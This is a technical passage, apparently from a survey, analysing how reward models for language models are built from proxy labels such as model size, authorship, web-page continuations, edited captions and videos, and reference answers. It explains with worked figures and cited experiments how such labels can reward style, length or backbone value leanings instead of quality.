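Suppose next that the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 10%, and that within each model's answers, bullet points are unrelated to quality. A program gives 1 point to answers with bullet points and 0 to all others. In 81% of pairs, only the larger model's answer has bullet points, and in 18% the two answers tie. Since ties count as half, the program's observed AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, far above the perfect judge's 0.60.

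For any yes-or-no feature, the observed AUC is one half plus half the gap between the two sources' rates. Quality has a gap of 20 points here and bullet points a gap of 80. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the same ordering. The table shows the lowest loss that a reward model can reach with each kind of information, and how well it would then tell good answers from bad ones when both come from the same model:

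| Information used | Observed AUC | Bradley–Terry loss | AUC for quality within one model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Quality | 0.60 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| Bullet points | 0.90 | 0.179 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.170 | 0.91 |

With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the reward model would behave as in the bottom row, counting bullet points first and using quality mainly to break ties. That gives 0.91 for the two models in the example, because each formats its answers fairly consistently. For a policy that uses bullet points half the time, the figure drops to 0.75.

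A real reward model may not learn to judge quality, which is harder than counting bullet points. Once the model detects bullet points, adding a perfect judgement of quality lowers the loss by only 0.009, so training gives it only a weak signal to learn this.

The premise that good answers from both sources look alike fails here. Nine in ten of the larger model's good answers have bullet points, compared with one in ten of the smaller model's. The premise is plausible for gamma rays, which carry no trace of how the laboratory sorted them, but Sun and colleagues found that language models leave traces of themselves in nearly everything they write.

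If the premise holds, no scoring rule in this example could have an observed AUC above 0.60. A reward model that predicts the labels much better than that must be using something other than quality, so high accuracy on ranked-source labels can be a bad sign.

Real models give similar numbers. According to Geng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B solves 77.7% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 66.2%. A perfect checker of final answers would therefore have an observed AUC of 0.56 on that pair. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reported that, for one pair of Gemma models on the same benchmark, picking the longer answer identifies the larger model 87% of the time.

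### Noise in real preference data

Researchers still often test a reward model's robustness to noise by flipping labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which researchers pick a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the chosen and rejected answers. Passing this test shows that a reward model can cope with random errors, which are the least harmful kind.

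Human labels also contain a lot of other noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, which supplied some of POLAR's fine-tuning prompts, are noisy. If those errors were random, a developer could compensate for them with about 21 times as much data. But the paper argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content and on how the two answers relate.

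If we knew the flip rate for each kind of answer, we could correct for it, but we generally can't learn it from noisy labels alone. Suppose that 60% of users give a thumbs-up to answers of a certain kind. Perhaps 60% of those answers deserve it and nobody clicks by mistake, or perhaps all of them deserve it and 40% of the clicks are mistakes. We couldn't tell which, however many more clicks of the same kind we collected.

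*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a small set of trusted labels. A small network estimates two flip rates for each answer: the chance that a good answer is marked as bad, and the chance that a bad answer is marked as good. The method uses these rates to correct the labels mathematically, and adjusts the network until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains with a loss that accounts for the estimated rates.

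Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets to which they had added noise. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and made the flip rate of the others depend on the answer. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
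| One flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| A flip rate for each answer | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Assuming a single flip rate recovered only part of the performance lost to the noise. However, the noise was artificial, and the method works on ratings of single answers, so it would need further work to handle pairs. Correcting ranked-source labels this way also requires trusted labels from someone or something that can judge quality, so the developer's method would then depend on judgements.

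### Patterned errors are sometimes harmless

Errors that depend on the answers aren't always worse than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons of short stretches of movement and deliberately mislabeled between 10% and 40% of them. They used RIME, a training method that filters out suspicious labels and was designed for random errors. For a running robot with 30% wrong labels, the final score was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on pairs that the reward model scored as nearly equal. At 40%, the scores were 309 and 2. But for a walking robot at 30%, random errors did more damage, with a final score of 363 compared with 498 for errors on nearly equal pairs.

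Li and colleagues also had a small vision-language model compare images from CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The model was wrong 45.8% of the time. With random errors at that rate, the learner failed completely and scored −2,237. With the model's own labels, it scored −201, while the best runs scored about −22. Most of the model's mistakes were between similar images, and confusing a pole that leans 3 degrees with one that leans 4 does little harm. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its labels led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate. That comparison rests on a single run, but it suggests that the error rate alone can understate the damage as well as overstate it.

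Some disagreements between GPT-4o and the size rule may be harmless in this way. When two answers are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one is labeled as better.

A strong bias can also cancel out. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, asked a vision-language model which of two images showed a robot arm closer to its goal. In four tasks it chose the second image between 81% and 94% of the time. In the button-pressing task its labels were only 59.4% accurate, but they still helped the robot learn faster than a hand-designed reward did. Wrong labels do less harm in this set-up because they only guide exploration, and the true reward still determines which behaviour is best. The order of the images was also random, so the bias favoured each image equally often.

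A preference for the second image is a highly systematic error, but shuffling the images turned it into random noise because an image's position then had nothing to do with its content. Shuffling can't do the same for a larger model's style, because features such as bullet points are part of the answer and stay with it when the order is shuffled. A developer could have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, but paraphrasing made Sun and colleagues' classifiers only slightly less accurate on chat answers.

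### Combining several weak rules

Another approach is to use several labelling rules and hope that they make different mistakes. ALMoST did this in a simple way. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed the general method for tasks such as finding sentences that link a gene to a disease. An expert writes a handful of rules, such as one that checks a database and one that looks for a pattern in the wording. The rules can conflict and needn't be very accurate. A statistical model estimates each rule's reliability from the rules' votes, without any correct labels, and then combines the votes.

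*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to calculate the accuracy of three rules from their votes alone. Accuracy runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to +1 (always right), and agreement between two rules also runs from −1 to +1. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the agreement between two rules equals the product of their accuracies.

Suppose that the agreements are 0.30 between rules 1 and 2, 0.24 between rules 1 and 3, and 0.20 between rules 2 and 3. With accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, this means

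$$a_1a_2=0.30,\qquad a_1a_3=0.24,\qquad a_2a_3=0.20$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

$$a_1^2=\frac{0.30\times0.24}{0.20}=0.36$$

so a₁ = 0.6, and then a₂ = 0.5 and a₃ = 0.4. In ordinary terms, the rules are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right 84.5% of the time.

But a₁² = 0.36 has a second solution, −0.6, which makes the other two −0.5 and −0.4. The products are the same, so the rules would agree with one another exactly as often if they were right only 20%, 25% and 30% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether the rules usually pick the better answer or the worse one. Same-policy labels have this ambiguity, and collecting more votes doesn't remove it.

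Removing it requires an assumption about how accurate the rules are. Fu and colleagues assume that the votes are better than random on average. Ratner and colleagues assume in their main theorem that every rule is right 80% to 90% of the time, which they call roughly consistent with their experience of what users write. These assumptions are sensible for an expert's rules about genes and diseases. But for a rule such as "the larger model's answer is better", assuming that the rule is usually right means assuming that larger models usually give better answers, which the rule already took for granted.

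Independence is harder to defend. For example, three rules might each pick the longer answer 95% of the time, regardless of quality, when the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. The rules would agree with one another at 0.81, so the calculation would give each an accuracy of 0.9, or 95% right, but each would pick the better answer only 59% of the time. The calculation correctly measures how well the rules track what they have in common, which here is length. Fu and colleagues let users declare that certain rules share errors, which helps if users know about the shared errors. Rules that use language models to judge language models probably share quite a few errors that nobody has noticed.

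### An exact label for the wrong target

Two datasets can be built from the two models with 70% and 50% good answers. In the first, perfect judges label pairs by quality, and then a fault flips 40% of their labels at random. In the second, a program records without error which answer came from the larger model. The second looks cleaner when we check both against quality, because among pairs with exactly one good answer, its labels favour the good one 70% of the time, compared with 60% in the first.

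The dataset with random label errors is the better one to train on, if it is large enough. As it grows, the errors cancel out and the reward model approaches a perfect ranking by quality. In the other dataset, the labels record which of two models wrote each answer. As that dataset grows, the reward model approaches the log ratio of the two models, which includes differences in style such as the use of bullet points. A developer who mistook its 30% of misleading labels for random noise might collect six times as much data to overcome them, but this would only make the reward model more precise at measuring which model wrote an answer.

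The first dataset has noisy labels for the right target. The second was labelled by a program that measures the wrong target exactly. Running the program again would give each pair the same label, so averaging cannot remove the error. Larger datasets, symmetric losses and votes among similar rules all help against noise, but changing the target requires different sources or judgements of quality.

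In practice the two problems occur together, and the relabelling experiment gives some idea of how they combine. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the size rule's hardly changed the average benchmark score. But in the individual results that Geng and colleagues list, the score on a test of truthfulness rose from 57.7 to 62.4, and the score on a test of competition maths fell from 42.6 to 40.6. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. If it isn't, the two sets of labels trained the model towards somewhat different targets, and the difference did not show up in the average.

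## Assuming that real text is better than altered text

A developer who ranks answers by which model wrote them also rewards the higher-ranked model's style. One way to avoid this is to have a program treat an existing text as the good answer and pair it with a text from somewhere else or with a damaged copy. The assumption that the original is better then stands in for human preferences. If the program changes "red fence" in a caption to "blue fence", hardly anyone would dispute that assumption.

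### True continuations of web pages

The simplest version doesn't alter any text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split web pages about mathematics into an opening and a continuation. Their reward model learns to score an opening's true continuation above those of the other pages in the same batch. With 32 pages in a batch, each opening gives 31 comparisons. In place of human preferences, the method, which they call reward-based scaling, uses the assumption that the text that followed an opening is a better response to it than text from another page.

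One of the sample pages has a problem about finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet. The page gives the right answer, 16 feet, followed by a request to report mistakes, a calculator recommendation and a list of similar problems. Depending on where the program cuts the page, the "better answer" may be mostly links.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, Li and colleagues derive the ideal score for mismatched pairs like these:

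$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Here p(y | x) is how often continuation y follows opening x, and p(y) is how often it follows any opening. The score rewards text for fitting the opening, so a continuation can score well without being correct. Suppose that 5% of all continuations are about geometry, that this rises to 90% after a geometry opening, and that 80% of continuations are correct, whatever their topic. A correct geometry continuation then scores log((0.9 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8)) = 2.89. A wrong one also scores 2.89, because the 20% error rate cancels in the same way.

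The cancellation fails when the right answer depends on the question. "16 feet" is far more common after the room problem than elsewhere and "18 feet" isn't, so the right answer gets the higher ideal score. That makes mathematics a good subject for the method. But a popular misconception is also far more common after its question than elsewhere, so it can score as high as the right answer.

Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens, about 1/330,000 of what POLAR-7B used. Average scores on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer, rose by up to 7.7 points, and scores on its maths questions rose by up to 16.1. Safety scores rose too, and because the training pages were about maths, the backbone very likely contributed to that gain. Overall scores were still low. The 3-billion-parameter Llama version scored 36.2%, compared with about 26% for the same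 model with an untrained scoring layer and 74.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2 at the same size.

As with POLAR, the method may be more useful as preparation for training on human labels. When Fan and colleagues then trained the Llama model on curated human preferences, it gained 10.4 points if it had first trained on web pages and 6.5 if it hadn't. The gains on safety questions were 24.4 and 8.1 points.

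### A reward model with an untrained scoring layer

Fan and colleagues also trained two Llama policies by reinforcement learning, with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a control, they repeated the runs with the same backbone and a scoring layer whose weights were still random. The table shows the share of maths problems that each policy solved:

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
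| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 0.268 | 0.789 | 0.423 | 0.876 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 0.399 | 0.812 | 0.428 | 0.879 |
| Trained on web pages | 0.420 | 0.823 | 0.437 | 0.886 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 0.439 | 0.819 | 0.465 | 0.884 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3B policy gained 15.2 points with the trained reward model and 13.1 with the untrained one. Training the reward model on web pages thus added 2.1 points on MATH, and it added 0.7 to 1.1 in the other columns. Fan and colleagues note that the trained version does better in every comparison and conclude that the improvements come from what it learned, not from its starting weights. The consistency supports their conclusion, but the conclusion is mostly wrong for the largest gain in the table, because the policy made 86% of that gain with the untrained reward model. Every figure is also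 the best result from five epochs of training, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

A random, untrained layer presumably doesn't teach mathematics. But it gives the same answer the same score every time, and its input comes from a backbone that has already processed the answer. It may therefore happen to reward something useful, such as finishing in the requested format. The runs capped answers at 512 tokens, so a policy could solve more problems just by learning to finish in time. Fan and colleagues don't report what the layer rewarded.

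Other researchers have had gains from rewards that carry even less information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer-checking, describes runs in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The training algorithm may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have memorised many of the test problems. Neither explanation easily accounts for Fan and colleagues' result, because their policies were Llama models, which gained little or got worse in the random-reward runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the evidence on random rewards as conflicting.

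Such gains are at least possible. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that training on purely random rewards takes in no information from the answer-checker, and points out that the policy can still change in a definite direction because it keeps learning from the prompts and its own answers. So we can't conclude from a policy's improvement that its reward model had learned anything about quality without knowing how much the policy would have improved with an untrained reward model.

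### When more candidates made the choice worse

A reward model can also be used for *best-of-N selection*, where the policy generates N answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. A larger N should help, since the best of 64 answers is usually better than the best of 4.

Fan and colleagues found that this depended on a small extra term in the loss, which penalises scores far from zero. With this *score-centring*, accuracy on GSM8K rose as N grew and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of picking an answer at random.

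Shifting every score equally wouldn't change which candidate is selected, but centring also kept the gaps between scores much smaller. Fan and colleagues reason that noisy web data can't justify extreme scores. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to get an extreme score by mistake, and the selection rule always takes the highest. The failure appeared on GSM8K, where the right answers are available, but not on held-out web pages, where both versions learned to score true continuations above false ones.

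### Changing a fact in a caption

Li and colleagues' caption scorer, a small layer on a frozen vision-language model, has only 2,048 weights in its smallest version. The preferred caption is one that a person wrote for the image. A program makes the rejected caption in one of five ways:

| What the program does | Share of pairs | Length compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes one colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 1.00 |
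| Changes every colour, number and spatial word | 15% | 1.00 |
| Replaces the ending with another caption's | 17% | 0.82 |
| Reorders the sentences and drops about 30% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Uses another image's caption | 8% | 1.10 |

Making the pairs requires no language model, and one processor core can make 22,000 of them in ten seconds. In place of human preferences, the method assumes that the altered caption describes the image less well than the original.

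Unlike mismatched pairs, edits can teach a reward model to prefer correct captions. Suppose that a share η of the original captions are correct, that an edit turns a correct caption into a wrong one and vice versa, and that the original is always labeled as better. Li and colleagues show that the ideal score then puts the correct version ahead by log(η/(1 − η)), which is 1.39 if 80% of the originals are correct. For mismatched pairs with the same error rate everywhere, the lead was zero.

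Their experiments support this. A version trained only on captions from other images got 99% of its training comparisons right but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. It isn't obvious why mismatches worked better for Fan and colleagues. They argue that maths pages share so much vocabulary and formatting that the reward model has to check whether a continuation follows. Captions of unrelated photographs are much easier to tell apart.

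For most of the comparisons in a batch, the ideal score is again the log of a density ratio:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

The denominator is the probability that the editing program would produce the caption, averaged over all the captions it might have started from. So a caption scores higher the less it looks like the program's output. As Li and colleagues point out, the formula has no term for how wrong the caption is.

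This raises the worry that the model only learns to detect tampering. Li and colleagues tested this by editing captions in ways that kept them true. The 2-billion-parameter version ranked the original higher 51.2% of the time, which is about chance, while a simple measure of how probable the text was ranked the original higher 91% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked the edited caption higher 71% of the time, which is odd but does not indicate a bias towards unaltered text.

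### Preferring people's captions to a model's

The most informative control in the paper keeps the human captions but replaces the edited ones with captions that the policy wrote for the same images, which serve as the rejected captions. The rule "prefer the human" seems at least as safe as "prefer the larger model", since most of us would trust a careful person to describe a photograph more accurately than a small language model would.

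The resulting reward model scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. It also did worse than chance in all four tests of choosing the best of 16 captions. In one of them, 42.2% of the captions it chose mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37.0% of captions picked at random.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model "learned to tell a human author from a model". Models wrote both answers to each benchmark question, and the answer that looks more human evidently tends to be the worse one. Perhaps the better models write in a more polished style that few people use in captions.

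In a second control, the preferred caption was the policy's own and the rejected one was an altered copy of it. That version scored 68.9%, the same as the equivalent version trained on human captions and edits. The benchmark score therefore didn't depend on whether a person wrote the preferred captions, but it fell sharply when the preferred and rejected captions had different authors.

This is a problem for any label that tracks authorship, including POLAR's same-policy labels and the size rule. Here, differences in style so outweighed differences in accuracy that the reward model became worse than useless, even though the preferred author was very probably the better one. In reinforcement learning, as in this benchmark, none of the candidates comes from the preferred author.

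But the control is an extreme case, so it shows how badly authorship labels can fail, not how often they do. It uses only two very different authors and a tiny scoring layer that can't adjust the backbone. By contrast, the two Qwen models that Geng and colleagues compared belong to one family and probably write more alike, and POLAR trains its whole network on 184 policies.

### How the choice of edits changes the reward

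Editing a caption holds the author fixed, so the weights depend on which edits the developer includes. Li and colleagues tested this with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one scorer on the quarter of edits that lowered CLIP's measure most and another on a quarter that hardly changed it. The two scored about the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (60.3% and 59.7%). On VL-RewardBench, the first scorer was better at judging hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%) and worse at reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

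Part of the difference between the two rewards may come from whether the edits fell near the start or the end of a caption. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs the edit came after that limit, and the "invisible" group came from those pairs.

The contrast is larger in the full results, where the 2-billion-parameter model got 42.5% of VL-RewardBench's general questions right with all five kinds of alteration and 63.0% with single-word edits alone. The two runs also used datasets of different sizes, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the edits.

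These general questions also qualify the paper's headline result. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench by 72.4% to 65.8%, but it got only 47.5% of the general questions right. It won because 60% of the benchmark tests for hallucination, where it scored 81.0%. Training on altered facts had made it good at noticing them. On another benchmark's questions about general preference, it scored 63.6%, compared with GPT-4o's 69.0%.

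The models also learned some preferences that nobody chose and that none of the edits taught. Changing one word leaves a caption's length almost unchanged, so most of the pairs give a model no reason to prefer long or short answers. Yet the trained models had strong, opposite preferences about length. Scores fell with length in the 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57) and rose with it in the 8-billion-parameter model (+0.44). In a benchmark category on safety and bias where length reveals which answer is correct, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

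Li and colleagues used labelled answers to choose a layer of the backbone, and those labels had a large effect. At 4 billion parameters, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer on Multimodal RewardBench, while no change to the training procedure, such as using four times as many pairs or a different loss, moved the score by more than 1.4 points. They treat that benchmark as development data and use the other benchmarks to test the method.

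### Planted errors and real ones

Noticing a planted error is easier than choosing a good caption. When Li and colleagues put altered copies among a policy's own captions, their models ranked a caption above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. Yet when the 8-billion-parameter model chose from 16 unaltered captions, its choices mentioned absent objects 1.2 to 3.4 points more often than the policy's default caption did. The policy's real mistakes are evidently not much like planted ones such as swapped colour words.

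Li and colleagues then replaced the edits with the policy's own outputs, which a program had sorted into right and wrong. For captions, the program compares the text with human-compiled lists of the objects in each image, so the training again relied on human judgement, in this case about what the pictures contain. The captions the new reward model chose mentioned absent objects 5.1 points less often than the default captions, but the model's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. Li and colleagues also used the same object lists to measure mentions of absent objects, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the captions became more accurate in other ways.

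Random labels again did surprisingly well when the policy itself was trained on pairs of its own captions. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an absent object. Training on the reward model's choices cut this to 39.0%, compared with 41.2% for pairs with a randomly chosen winner and 41.4% for pairs checked by the program.

### Altered videos

*IsoVRBench* extends the approach to generated video, with eight alterations and the same rule that the original is always better. Five of them keep the generator fixed:

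- shuffling segments of the clip
- freezing frames so that the motion stutters
- regenerating the motion between fixed frames
- changing one detail in the prompt
- rendering the clip in 8 refinement steps instead of 50

The other three replace the generator with a weaker one, so they are ranked-source labels. Leaving them out of the training data lowered accuracy on three sets of human preferences by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Most of the useful signal therefore came from pairs of clips with the same source.

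The developers also checked their assumption that automatic labels could stand in for human judgments. Raters compared 45 pairs for each alteration and agreed with the automatic label 96.4% of the time, though only 84% of the time for clips with fewer refinement steps. The check is worth copying and takes little work, since it needed only 360 pairs for a training set of 160,000.

Reward models do learn to detect the alterations they train on. People could always tell a shuffled clip from the original, while the best existing reward model did so 60.8% of the time. The model trained on altered clips alone reached 84.9% on new prompts. However, a video generator trained against it got slightly worse at showing movements in the order that a prompt asks for, and its score fell from 19.9% to 17.7%. People still preferred its videos to those of a generator trained with the human-labelled VideoReward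 56.2% of the time. The paper's ethics statement warns against treating the material as a standalone measure of safety, factuality or human values.

### When is the original better?

In Li and colleagues' formula, the result depends on η, the share of original texts that are correct. If η is 95%, the correct version scores 2.94 higher than the wrong one. If it is 50%, the two versions score the same. If it is 30%, perhaps because web pages repeat a myth more often than they correct it, the wrong version scores 0.85 higher. More data reinforces this kind of systematic label error.

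Many differences between answers never appear in the pairs. Suppose a woman asks whether to take the car keys away from her father, who has begun to drive badly, and she gets two answers. One is to talk to him and his doctor first. The other is to hide the keys and tell him they are lost. Both answers are fluent, and neither contains a factual error.

Reward-based scaling would favour whichever advice is more typical of pages that open with such a question, and so pass on what people who write about ageing parents tend to recommend. Edits to colours and numbers give no guidance, because none of them changes whether advice is honest. A reward model trained on them would still score the two answers differently, just as Li and colleagues' models had preferences about length that most of their pairs gave no basis for.

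A developer could add an edit that turns honest advice into deceptive advice and label the original as better. That would work if more than half of the originals gave the better advice. Anyone can check the colour of the fence in a caption by looking at the picture, but in the car keys example someone would have to decide which advice is better, and the method was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

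## Values inherited from the backbone and the reference answers

A reward model may score the two pieces of advice about the car keys differently even if its training comparisons have nothing to do with honesty. Part of the difference can come from the backbone, which learned from a vast amount of text about parents, driving and lies before developers added a scoring layer. In a method such as POLAR, part can also come from the reference answer. A developer who checked every comparison label could still miss both sources, because the labels don't show them.

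### "Freedom" or "Love"

The most direct evidence about backbones comes from ordinary reward models trained on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used *exhaustive token search*, a method Christian and others introduced in 2025, in which the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the one-token answers the model scores highest and lowest.

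In the 2025 work, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a psychology dictionary that lists words of *agency*, which concern a person's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and words of *communion*, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored only 263 dictionary words on these versions, because each score takes a separate run of the model. They used the full search only for lists of top answers and for reward models they trained themselves.

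When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This matters because a model that simply scored the word "love" highly would rank it high for both questions.

Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, mostly failed this check. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Those differences may reflect vocabulary more than values.

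Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, five of the top ten answers from Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

### The same gap in the underlying models

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model give to the same words. They found the gap in both the chat and pre-trained versions, so at least part of it was there before either company trained its model to be an assistant.

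They also treated the difference between the two models as a reward. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, then log(q/p) is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever write dominate this ratio. If Gemma gives a stray token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 6.9. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

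$$\text{mixture-weighted log ratio}=\frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q-\log p\big)$$

The word now scores 0.63, and the stray token scores almost nothing. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the weighted score ranked all ten highest.

Among the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" scored highest (0.504) for the "greatest thing ever" question, and "Love" scored second lowest (−0.386). The pair of asterisks that starts bold type scored lowest (−0.506). These scores directly measure values in the difference between two policies, but they also reflect a formatting habit of about the same size. Across 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" outscored "Love" every time, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

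The weighted score shows which differences matter in behaviour, but reinforcement learning would use the plain log ratio as its reward.

POLAR's policy pool includes both Llama and Gemma models. On questions like this one, a reward model could use the lean towards freedom or love as a clue to which model wrote an answer. Training on same-policy labels would then lead it to reward "Freedom" after a reference from Llama and "Love" after one from Gemma. But Christian and colleagues didn't test a reward model pre-trained on policy differences, and most of POLAR's training texts are continuations of web pages, where this clue would rarely appear.

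### How much preference data removes the gap?

Christian and colleagues tested whether training on preferences removes the backbone's influence by training their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then levelled off. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words such as "families", but the gap didn't close.

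More data reduced the difference between these two backbones, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to offset it. But a third backbone, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs.

They also found a striking gap between published Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The developers of those models added a penalty to preserve the backbone's ability to write text, and that penalty may also have preserved the backbone's leanings. This case therefore doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few for a standard reward model.

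POLAR's 150,000 human rankings exceed the estimated 100,000, but that estimate covers only one pair of values and one pair of backbones. It also assumes that preference training starts directly from the backbone, whereas POLAR first trains on 3.6 trillion tokens of policy text. That much training could erase the backbone's leanings, but it could also leave many of them in place, because same-policy labels don't consistently favour either love or freedom.

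One-word answers are also very different from advice about car keys. The 2025 work found similar patterns in answers of up to about nine tokens, but nobody knows how much the lean towards agency or communion affects scores for whole paragraphs.

Backbones contain moral knowledge that could matter there. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tested four pre-trained models without any chat training. For each model, it searched, without using human labels, for sets of moral labels that were consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The resulting labels matched human judgements in NormBank at least 81% of the time. One model reached 96% accuracy on everyday moral questions from another benchmark, but only 60% on comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant. A backbone may therefore be able to predict what most people would think of hiding the keys,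 but the scoring layer won't necessarily reward the answer that those people would approve of.

### Whoever writes the references

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. One candidate answer refuses and recommends seeing a doctor, and the other gives the standard dose with a warning. POLAR compares each candidate with a reference answer and tends to score higher whichever one does what the reference does, whether that is refusing or giving a dose. The prompt, candidates and reward model are the same either way, so whoever wrote the reference has decided which candidate scores higher.

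For reinforcement learning, one of four assistants from OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote each reference answer. Training by their developers had already shaped when these assistants refuse, how long their answers are and how much they agree with the user. A policy rewarded for resembling them picks up those tendencies, including any that came from the two companies' annotators.

Drawing the reference answer at random from four assistants weakens the habits that only one of them has. Suppose matching the reference is worth 4 points and three of the four assistants refuse the painkiller question. Refusing then beats answering by 4 points three times in four and loses by 4 points the rest of the time, so its average advantage is 2 points. If all four refuse, the advantage is 4 points, and if they split evenly, it is zero. The policy therefore learns most strongly what the assistants have in common.

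A much cruder reward shows how much the author matters. BLEU, a formula from machine translation, counts how many runs of one to four words an answer shares with a reference and penalises answers that are too short. It has no trained weights and so no backbone. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used it to predict which of two chatbot answers real users had preferred:

| Rule for picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
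| --- | --- |
| BLEU, references from five models | 74.2% |
| BLEU, reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |

The best result is within four points of a reward model with 27 billion parameters. Since the formula never changes, the references must account for the gap of more than 11 points between results with Claude or GPT-4o references and results with the small Qwen model's. Length may matter as well as quality. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the extra text obscured the useful matches.

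They also used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is close to a control that Dou and colleagues did not run, replacing POLAR with a plain similarity score. The references were a mixture of human and model answers. With BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. It reached 45.9 with a trained reward model, 40.0 with direct imitation of the references and 35.3 with random rewards. Reinforcement learning can therefore beat imitation of the same references even when the reward is only word overlap, although for a Llama model imitation did slightly better than BLEU (33.2 against 32.2). These figures don't show how much POLAR would gain over BLEU, because the policies and data differ from POLAR's.

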